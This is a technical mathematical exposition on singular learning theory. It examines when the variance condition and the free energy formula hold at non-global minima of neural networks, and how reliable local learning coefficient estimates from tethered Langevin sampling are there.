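Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished. They then used a computer-assisted proof to bound the remaining gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third-order terms, and to show that a true local minimum lies within a tiny distance of the stopping point. They found such minima for $n=k$ at every size from 6 to 20. Of 1,000 random starts at each size, 0.3% ended at such a minimum for $k=6$, 34.6% for $k=10$ and 94% for $k=20$.

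The Hessian is positive definite at these minima, so they are regular and the relatively finite variance condition holds at all of them. At $n=k=6$ there are 36 parameters, so $\lambda(w^*) = 18$. The self-realizable coefficient is also 18, because no two of the six neurons are parallel and their gradients are linearly independent.

The margin may be small, however. At $k=6$ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 0.0047. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient part is at most $n/2 = 3$ in any unit direction. Together these give $c \ge 0.0008$ close to the minimum, which guarantees only that the point remains a minimum when the residual is enlarged by about 0.16%. The bound is crude, and the real margin could be much larger.

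Extra neurons make these minima rarer and flatter. With $n=k+1$, Safran and Shamir found none at some sizes, and at $k=13$ the smallest eigenvalue at the minima they found averaged 0.0015. With $n \ge k+2$, they found none up to $n=20$. Training the output weights as well would not affect the condition at the minima they found. For a positive output weight $a_i$, $a_i\max(0, w_i\cdot x) = \max(0, a_iw_i\cdot x)$, so the function depends only on the products $a_iw_i$. At $n=k=6$, the six extra parameters add six directions that leave the function unchanged, so the coefficient remains 18.

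ReLU units do break the analyticity assumption here, though in an unexpected place. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks, and Safran and Shamir have a closed form for the loss in terms of lengths and angles. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta \ge 0$, the mean squared difference between their ReLU outputs is

$$\tfrac12\theta^2 - \tfrac{1}{3\pi}\theta^3 + \dots$$

The angle is an absolute value, so the cubic term has no power series at $\theta=0$. The population loss is therefore analytic only where no neuron is zero or parallel to another neuron or to a target neuron. This holds at the non-global minima in the proof but not at the global minimum, where each neuron coincides with a target neuron. The self-generated loss $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$ is also not analytic at any $w^*$, because it compares each neuron with its own position at $w^*$.

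This is not a problem at regular minima, where the free energy formula requires only a quadratic expansion of the population loss and a log likelihood that is Lipschitz in $w$, with a suitable moment bound. Both hold here. At a degenerate ReLU minimum, analyticity of the population loss would still give a volume law, but Watanabe's proof of the free energy formula also divides the power series of the log density ratio $f$ by a monomial. For a ReLU network, $f$ has no such series in $w$, even if averaging over Gaussian inputs makes the population loss analytic. The residual test can still be checked at such a minimum, but passing it does not by itself establish the formula.

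With finitely many possible inputs, a minimum can also lie exactly at a kink. Kawaguchi and colleagues exclude such points from their theorem and leave them to future work.

### A small network inside a larger one

In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari found a way to build non-global minima from smaller networks. They start at a local minimum of a narrow network with one hidden layer and one output, choose a hidden neuron with incoming weights $u$ and output weight $v$, and replace it with two copies. Both copies keep the incoming weights $u$, and their output weights are $sv$ and $(1-s)v$. The network computes the same function for every $s$, so one point of the narrow network becomes a line in the wide one. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) extends the construction to deeper networks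 and to several copies, and shows that every point on the line is stationary.

To find out which points are minima, pull the two copies apart by a vector $z$, setting their incoming weights to $u+(1-s)z$ and $u-sz$. The first-order changes cancel. For a smooth activation $\sigma$, what remains is

$$\delta \approx \tfrac12s(1-s)\,v\,\sigma''(u\cdot x)\,(z\cdot x)^2, \qquad K^* \approx \tfrac12s(1-s)\,z^\top Gz,$$

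where $G = -v\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\sigma''(u\cdot x)\,xx^\top]$. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use a matrix of this kind, which they call the inner Hessian, to classify all such plateaus. If the narrow minimum has a positive definite Hessian and $G$ is positive definite, the points with $0<s<1$ are local minima. Outside that interval the sign of $s(1-s)$ changes and the points are saddles. If $G$ is negative definite the two cases are swapped, and if it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point is a saddle.

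Both papers study the training loss, but the algebra is the same with an expectation in place of the sum. The minima are not global whenever the wider network can fit the target better at other parameter values.

Relatively finite variance holds at all of these minima when $G$ is definite. The line of equivalent parameters is a smooth one-dimensional surface, the function is constant along it, and the loss has positive curvature in every other direction, so the sufficient case described above applies. In the directions that separate the copies, the noise is much smaller than usual, since $K^*$ grows like $\|z\|^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ only like $\|z\|^4$. The ball must exclude the saddles beyond the ends of the interval, so it must shrink as $s$ approaches 0 or 1.

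The two coefficients differ here. Let the narrow network have $d_0$ parameters and let each neuron have $D$ inputs. The loss curves in $d_0 + D$ directions, so

$$\lambda(w^*) = \frac{d_0 + D}{2}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{self}}(w^*) = \frac{d_0}{2} + \frac D4 .$$

The second value assumes that the second-order change from separating the copies is not a combination of the first-order changes available to the narrow network. Separating the copies raises the loss only at fourth order when the labels are self-generated, but at second order with the real labels, because of the residual.

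For a narrow network with three inputs, five hidden neurons and no biases, $d_0=20$ and the two coefficients are 11.5 and 10.75. The narrow network's own coefficient is 10, so adding a copy raises the coefficient by 1.5 without changing the function at $w^*$.

With several outputs, the construction usually produces saddles instead. Fukumizu and colleagues define a second matrix $F$, which measures how the errors on the different outputs correlate with first-order changes in the neuron. With one output, stationarity forces $F=0$. With more than one, $F$ can be nonzero. If it is, and $G$ is definite, every split with nonzero shares is a saddle. The local learning coefficient is then undefined, and the condition does not arise. *Embedding Principle* (2021) reports more generally that a bad local minimum of a narrow network may become a saddle with an escape direction in a wider one. *Non-attracting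 Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction of suboptimal minima to deep networks. A definite answer for deep networks requires the same check that the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes the function.

If $G$ is singular but not zero, second-order information does not determine whether the point is a minimum or whether the variance bound holds. Every direction $z$ with $Gz=0$ passes the kernel test, because the function does not change to first order when the copies separate. Answering both questions requires the third- and fourth-order terms.

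According to Fukumizu and colleagues, copying a ReLU neuron gives only saddles under mild conditions. They obtain minima by adding neurons that are inactive on all the training data. If the inputs are bounded, a neuron with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero on all of them, even after small changes to its weights. The added neurons' parameters then have no effect on $f$ near $w^*$, so the condition holds exactly when it holds for the narrow network, and the coefficient is the same. This construction fails with Gaussian inputs, because a neuron with nonzero incoming weights is active on some of them, however negative its bias.

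### Linear networks

Trager and colleagues call a critical point pure if the network's function is a critical point of the loss on the function space, and spurious if the critical point comes only from the parameterization. The minima made by copying a neuron are spurious but still satisfy the variance bound, so the free energy formula can apply at a spurious minimum.

A linear network's function is a product of matrices $W_h\cdots W_1$ with rank at most $r$, the smallest layer width. Trager and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex loss, this product has rank exactly $r$ at every non-global minimum. This is the constant-rank case, so the kernel test fully determines whether the condition holds. If the network has $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the matrices of rank $r$ form a surface of dimension $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}-r)$. When the test passes, both coefficients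 are half that dimension.

Linear networks have no non-global minima under ordinary squared error, so they provide no examples there. This remains true if the label noise has a fixed covariance matrix and the inputs span their space, because rescaling the inputs and outputs reduces the problem to ordinary distance between matrices without changing any ranks.

If the noise covariance depends on the input, the loss can become a more general quadratic form on matrices, and non-global minima can appear. A network with three inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs has six parameters, and the functions it can represent form a five-dimensional surface. Its non-global minima have coefficient $5/2$ unless the target lies on the discriminant. Trager and colleagues chose targets randomly in their experiment, so the probability of a target lying on the discriminant is zero, and the condition holds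 at the non-global minima they counted.

### Are failures exceptional?

There is a good argument that violations of the condition are rare. For a given network and direction of error, at most one size of residual violates it. Where the rank is constant, a violation also requires the two parts of the Hessian to cancel exactly in some direction, and usually requires the third-order term in that direction to vanish.

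Regular minima, by contrast, persist when the target changes slightly. Safran and Shamir use this to show that, when the input dimension is high, nearly all target networks of the sizes in their theorem have non-global minima. Since the minima they construct are regular, the condition also holds at those minima for nearly all of these targets.

The count of exceptional residuals does not give the probability that training ends at a parameter where the condition fails. The argument varies the target while keeping the network fixed, but training selects a network for a given target. A single function can also correspond to a whole surface of parameters, and the condition may be easier to satisfy at some of them than at others.

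Symmetric targets raise a more serious objection, because they are not generic and people often choose them. Suppose that rotating the inputs changes neither their distribution nor the target function, and that the network can compensate for any rotation by rotating its first-layer weights. Rotating $w^*$ then gives a continuous family of parameters with the same population loss. If rotation changes the network's function at $w^*$, this family includes parameters arbitrarily close to $w^*$ that give different functions. Essential uniqueness then fails on every ball around $w^*$, and so does the condition. This stays true if the target changes but keeps its symmetry, as long as the minimum persists and its function is not symmetric, so the condition normally fails at such minima when the target is symmetric.

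The quadratic neuron is the simplest example of the problem, which Safran and Shamir's networks narrowly avoid. When the input dimension exceeds $k$, rotations that fix the target's weight vectors preserve both the Gaussian input distribution and the target function. But the minima in the proof have no weight components in the extra dimensions, so these rotations leave every neuron unchanged. If even one neuron had a component outside the span of the target's weight vectors, the minimum would generally belong to a continuous family of minima that compute different functions.

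A discrete symmetry is less harmful. It produces separate copies of a minimum, and a small enough ball contains only one of them. It can still make failure easier to reach. If a reflection fixes $w^*$ and reverses the flat direction, it removes the third-order term, so the cancellation in the Hessian is the only coincidence still needed. The condition can then fail at an isolated point as the data vary along a path that preserves the reflection, as it does when the truth moves down the axis of the planar model.

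The genericity argument is therefore persuasive for a target with no special structure, but not when a continuous symmetry has been built into the data. Such a symmetry is usually known in advance, and the condition is easy to check by rotating the first-layer weights slightly and comparing the network's outputs before and after on the same inputs. If the outputs differ to first order, the condition fails at that minimum.

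## What estimates measure at a non-global minimum

For a large trained network, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling parameters near $w^*$ and averaging how much the loss rises. Nobody can resolve the singularity at $w^*$ by hand for a network that size, and computing the matrices of the kernel test exactly is rarely practical.

### The estimator

Lau and colleagues sample from a posterior that a Gaussian term tethers to $w^*$:

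$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Values below 1 flatten the posterior, so that it includes parameters with higher loss. The strength of the tether is $\gamma$. Writing $\mathbb{E}_{\beta,\gamma}$ for the mean under this posterior, the estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\beta,\gamma}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

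The volume law explains why this should equal the coefficient. If we ignore the tether and the sampling noise and assume $V(\varepsilon) = c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$, the excess loss $\varepsilon$ of a sampled parameter has density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. So $n\beta\varepsilon$ follows a gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$ and scale 1, whose mean is $\lambda$. This holds for any $\beta$, provided the volume law applies at excess losses of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$.

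Under the variance bound, choosing $\beta = 1/\log n$ makes the noise in $n\beta K_n$ tend to zero. At this temperature the posterior concentrates where $K^*$ is of order $(\log n)/n$, so the noise there is of order $\beta\sqrt{nK^*}$, or $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. The estimator converges slowly because its error is of order $\sqrt{\lambda/\log n}$, so going from $10^4$ samples to $10^8$ reduces the error only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

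Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameter slightly down the gradient, computed on a small batch of data, and adds Gaussian noise. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* notes that sampling with small batches is no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased.

Even with perfect sampling, the justification requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss and the local triplet to have relatively finite variance. It also depends on a conjecture by Lau and colleagues. They argue that the tethered posterior has a free energy expansion with some coefficient $\tilde\lambda(w^*)$, and conjecture that $\tilde\lambda(w^*) = \lambda(w^*)$ under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. They leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

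The accuracy tests do not cover non-global minima. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compares the estimator with a slower full-gradient sampler on small ReLU networks and finds that the two agree. It also finds that the estimator recovers the theoretical coefficients of deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In both cases a network of the same kind generated the labels, and the reference point was that network's parameter. Lau and colleagues got similar accuracy for linear networks at trained parameters, but these networks have no non-global minima under squared error.

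### What keeps the samples near a worse minimum

In the earlier model with mean $1 + w^4 - 2w^5$, the variance bound holds at the non-global minimum $w^*=0$, where the coefficient is $1/4$. The global minimum at $w=1$ has a loss lower by $1/2$, and the tether penalizes it by only $\gamma/2$. The exact tethered posterior therefore puts most of its mass near $w=1$ unless $\gamma$ is at least about $n\beta$. With a million samples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, far above the values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend. Perfect sampling with those values would give an estimate of about $-36{,}000$.

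A stronger tether does not solve the problem. At $\gamma = n\beta$, the quadratic tether dominates the quartic loss, and the estimate falls to about $3/(n\beta)$, or 0.00004. For the estimate to reflect the quartic loss, $\gamma$ must be well below $\sqrt{n\beta} \approx 270$. No value of $\gamma$ satisfies both requirements, so under exact sampling the conjecture fails at this minimum for large $n$.

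A Langevin chain started at $w^*=0$ would still give an estimate of about $1/4$. To leave, it would have to cross the barrier at $w=0.4$, where the excess loss is 0.0051. Multiplied by $n\beta$, this is about 370, and the crossing time grows exponentially with that product. The estimate is therefore right only because the barrier keeps the chain near $w^*=0$ and it never reaches its stationary distribution. At $n\beta=10$ the product is just 0.05, so only the tether could hold the chain in place.

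The tether also affects ordinary directions. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction at a critical point, that direction contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to the correct $1/2$ only if $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$.

### When the variance bound fails

In Watanabe's planar model, the volume exponent at $w^*=0$ is $1/4$ and the noise outweighs the loss. The tempered exponent is $\beta$ times the one in the free energy calculation, so the empirical minimiser $\hat a$ does not move if the sampling is exact and the tether is weak. The second derivative at $\hat a$ is now of order $n^{2/3}/\log n$, so the posterior is again narrow and nearly Gaussian around $\hat a$. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the mean of the exponent is $1/2$ above its minimum, so the estimator centred on $\hat a$ tends to $1/2$.

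Centred on $w^*$, it also includes the difference in empirical loss between the two points:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) \approx \frac12 - 0.595\,|\xi|^{4/3}\,\frac{n^{1/3}}{\log n},$$

up to a random term of order $n^{1/6}/\log n$. This tends to $-\infty$. For a sample with $\xi=1$ and $\eta=0$, the value is about $-3.8$ at a million observations and $-28$ at a billion. Neither choice of reference gives $1/4$.

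People nearly always use a parameter found by training, which is closer to $\hat a$ than to $w^*$. If the variance bound failed, the estimate would then be a plausible positive number that is too large. The same happens with the circle of quadratic neurons. Its coefficient is $1/2$, but an estimate centred on the empirical minimiser tends to 1, because noise gives the empirical loss a curvature along the circle that the population loss does not have.

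At a higher temperature, the estimator recovers the volume exponent. Suppose that $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ while $n\beta$ still grows, and that the sampler stays in the ball $B$. As in the earlier bound on the free energy, the noise in $nL_n$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$ over the ball, so its product with $\beta$ tends to zero. The tempered posterior then approaches the noiseless posterior, and the estimator tends to $\lambda(w^*)$. The argument uses neither the variance bound nor essential uniqueness, so it applies to every local minimum of an analytic loss.

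Such a chain has coarser resolution because it samples points with excess losses of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, far above $1/\sqrt n$, and the volume law may not apply at that scale. Its success is also not evidence about the free energy, which has $\beta=1$ and therefore noise at full strength.

### Negative estimates

A negative estimate usually has a simpler cause, which is that the reference point is not a minimum. If the loss has slope $g$ in some direction and no curvature, the tethered chain slides downhill and that direction contributes

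$$-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}.$$

Lau and colleagues list this cause and add that a chain can move from a true minimum into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the minimum, but warn that these changes could leave the neighbourhood under-explored or hide its geometry.

Computing the gradient on fresh data can distinguish a real slope from sampling noise. At a point that is not a minimum, the average gradient on independent samples keeps the same direction and size. In the planar model, the gradient at $w^*=0$ is $-\xi/\sqrt n$, which changes sign from one sample to another and shrinks as $n$ grows.

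A nonnegative estimate is less conclusive than a negative one. The curvature formula also holds for negative $h$, as long as $n\beta|h| < \gamma$. With $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction with curvature $-10$ contributes $-0.25$. At a saddle, a network can have many such directions and still have a large positive estimate if thousands of other directions curve upward.

For the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues manually removed runs with negative estimates or diverging chains, which they describe as rare. The remaining estimates fell when training used a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum. This pattern may well be real, but there is no theoretical value to compare the estimates with, and some of the removed runs may have been evidence that the reference point was not a minimum.

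### Polygons in a toy network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test at non-global critical points. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. Each data point has one nonzero coordinate, chosen at random, with a value uniform between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters, and the six columns of $W$ are vectors in the plane. At several critical points, the nonzero columns form a regular polygon.

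| Critical point | Theoretical $\lambda$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth column zero, sixth bias negative | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, sixth column zero, sixth bias 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Neither pentagon is a global minimum, because the hexagon has a lower loss. Each coefficient here is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and $\lambda = 17/2$. At the first pentagon, small changes to the sixth column and its bias also have no effect, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda = 14/2$.

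Chen and colleagues assume relatively finite variance in each region of parameter space to which they apply the free energy formula. For these three points, the residual test supports this assumption. Moving along the flat directions does not change the network's output on any data point, because rotation preserves $W^\top W$ and, at the first pentagon, the negative biases keep the affected units switched off. The bound therefore holds if the loss curves upwards in all the other directions. The squares (four-column polygons) are less straightforward because the loss is not analytic there.

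The formula predicts that the posterior moves from the first pentagon to the hexagon as the sample grows. If we halve the squared errors, as the likelihood used by Chen and colleagues requires, and ignore the constant terms, the two have equal free energy at about 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and report that the main transition predicted from the theoretical coefficients occurs. This directly supports the local formula at a non-global critical point, but the case is an easy one because the only degeneracy is flat directions that leave the function unchanged.

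They also estimated the coefficient during ordinary training. The loss fell in sudden drops between plateaus, and the estimate jumped up at each drop.

### Two basins in grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Cullen and colleagues study it in networks with one hidden layer of $K$ quadratic units that learn to add modulo a prime $p$. In their main experiment, they set $p=53$ and $K=1024$ and average over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy saturates almost at once. The estimated coefficient, which they compute from training data alone, rises to a peak and then falls as validation accuracy improves. They interpret the fall as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with a smaller coefficient.

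Their formulas alone do not predict this order. They derive a coefficient between $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12pK$ for the memorising solution, and $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$ for a generic generalising solution. At $p=53$ and $K=1024$, the memorising coefficient is between 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalising coefficient is 80,896. The generalising basin has the smaller coefficient only if far fewer than $K$ units contribute distinct functions. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by replacing $K$ with an effective number of units. That number would have to be below 344 for the generalising coefficient to fall below the top of the memorising range, and at most 35 for it to fall below the bottom.

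The two formulas also describe different parameter spaces, since the first layer is frozen in the memorising one. The generic value is too large for this task. The task has $53^2$ possible inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values. Where the best parameters form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards away from it, the coefficient is at most half that number, 74,438.5.

The estimates cannot be compared in absolute terms. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings on a fixed trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that comparisons between estimates require the same settings throughout. Even with the same settings, a comparison between two basins may not be valid if their curvatures differ, because the tether suppresses weakly curved directions more than strongly curved ones.

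A memorising network has a high loss on unseen pairs and need not be near any minimum of the population loss. Its local learning coefficient makes sense if we treat the training set as the whole distribution. The memorising and generalising basins then both contain near-global minima, and at an exact fit the truth is realizable and the variance condition holds. But the coefficient then measures the geometry of the training loss, and its statistical meaning applies to further draws from the same training pairs. Experiments have found that a lower coefficient accompanies better performance on unseen pairs, but Watanabe's theorem does not imply this in this setting.

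### An effective data distribution

The problem is sharper for large language models, because training usually stops well before any minimum. Estimates at such points are still often stable and positive. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proposes that the estimator responds to a simplified version of the data, for which $w^*$ may be a minimum.

They write the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map and use a singular value decomposition to split it into patterns they call modes. In a large text corpus, for example, one mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the continuation "to". They then drop the modes with small singular values and take the probability distribution nearest to what remains. This is the effective distribution $q^{(\chi)}$, where $\chi$ marks the cutoff.

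Their theorem compares two Langevin chains with the same injected noise, one using data from $q$ and the other data from $q^{(\chi)}$. Suppose that throughout the region the chains visit, the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than $A$ and the losses themselves by less than $B$. With equal step sizes and large enough samples and batches, the two estimates differ, with high probability, by at most about

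$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2n\beta B,$$

where $Q$ bounds the slope of the empirical loss and $M$ bounds its curvature. The idea behind small $A$ is that a network that has not learned a rare pattern may have almost no gradient towards learning it.

The theorem requires $Mn\beta < \gamma$. Chen and Murfet report that recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B used $n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 300$ and chains of 100 steps. With these settings, $M$ must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest curvature of about 150 in a ResNet with 270,000 parameters. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit on $M$ to 120.

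The requirement has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. If $n\beta h < \gamma$ in every direction, the tether is stronger than the loss everywhere, and by the curvature formula each direction contributes less than $1/4$ instead of $1/2$. The theorem therefore shows that two estimates agree in a regime where neither is close to a learning coefficient. The short chains add to the discrepancy because, with the smaller of the paper's two step sizes, $10^{-5}$, a chain reaches only about 26% of its stationary variance along a flat direction after 100 steps.

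The proposal explains why estimates can be insensitive to patterns the network has not learned. It also gives $\beta$ a practical meaning as a control on resolution. Raising $\beta$ makes the bound harder to satisfy, so the cutoff has to include rarer patterns.

If the estimate is interpreted as a coefficient for the effective distribution $q^{(\chi)}$, there is no single well-defined coefficient, because $q^{(\chi)}$ depends on the cutoff and the sampler. The theorem does not guarantee that $w^*$ is a minimum of the effective loss, and Chen and Murfet say that they do not completely resolve this point. The variance condition would also have to hold for $q^{(\chi)}$. It holds automatically if the network at $w^*$ reproduces $q^{(\chi)}$ exactly, in which case the coefficient is the self-realizable one.

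### Divergence from the trained network

One can also use the network's own distribution from the start. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of parameters whose outputs diverge little from those of the trained network. This divergence is never negative and is zero at $w^*$, so $w^*$ minimizes it globally, even if training stopped at a saddle or where the loss gradient was nonzero. As the permitted divergence goes to zero, the volume shrinks as a power of that divergence, with the self-realizable coefficient as the exponent.

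The same change works in the Langevin estimator, where the average divergence over the inputs between the predictions at $w^*$ and at $w$ replaces $L_n(w)$. Every term is non-negative, so the estimate can't be negative at any temperature or tether strength.

This fixes the problem but also removes a useful warning, because the divergence ignores the real labels and so can't show whether $w^*$ is a minimum for the task or a point from which the loss falls steeply. It can also miss structure that the labels create. The self-realizable coefficient is smaller than $\lambda(w^*)$ for the model $a^2x$ and larger for Watanabe's planar model, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound in general. It is a good measure of how precisely one must specify the parameters to preserve the network's behaviour, but a posterior for the original task may have little mass near $w^*$.

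### Varying the sample, the temperature and the tether

One should check the sampler before comparing settings. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the earlier samples. They also calculate the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means more numerical error and calls for smaller steps, although their text swaps the corrections for low and high rates.

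Dividing the estimate by $n\beta$ gives the sampled networks' mean excess loss over $w^*$, which shows how far the chain has moved in loss. An estimate of 50 at $n\beta = 10$ means that the sampled networks are worse than $w^*$ by 5 nats per prediction on average. For comparison, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats if it guessed uniformly. Such an estimate therefore describes badly damaged networks, regardless of how the volume law behaves at smaller excess losses.

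The next check is to vary $\gamma$ with everything else fixed. If the tether has little influence, the estimate is roughly constant over a range of values. A steady decline as $\gamma$ rises suggests that the tether is suppressing directions with low curvature. A sharp fall as $\gamma$ decreases suggests that the chain has reached lower loss. A plateau is consistent with a chain that stays in one basin, but it does not show that the basin's lowest point is $w^*$.

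Varying $\beta$ at fixed $n$ is harder to interpret, because it changes both the noise and the scale at which the chain explores the loss. For example, the excess loss $0.01a^2 + a^4$ is approximately quartic at large scales and approximately quadratic at small ones, so the estimate rises from $1/4$ towards $1/2$ as $\beta$ increases, and the variance bound may hold throughout.

To separate the two effects, hold $n\beta$ fixed and change $n$. The scale then stays the same and only the noise changes. Numerical integration for the planar model, with $n\beta = 1{,}000$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and a negligible tether, gives:

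| $n$ | $\beta$ | Centred on the empirical minimiser | Centred on $w^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.71 |
| $10^6$ | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| $10^8$ | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the estimate changes greatly with $n$, and by more than it varies between chains, then sampling noise affects it at that scale. A variance bound that holds with a very small constant has the same effect on any available sample, so the change does not prove that the bound fails.

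Stable estimates are even weaker evidence that the bound holds. With $10^8$ or more samples, the planar estimates at this $n\beta$ agree with each other and with the volume exponent, even though the bound fails. The bound must hold for excess losses down to zero, but a chain at fixed $n\beta$ does not test it below about $1/(n\beta)$. Raising $n\beta$ together with $n$ extends the test to smaller excess losses, but any finite set of runs leaves still smaller ones untested.
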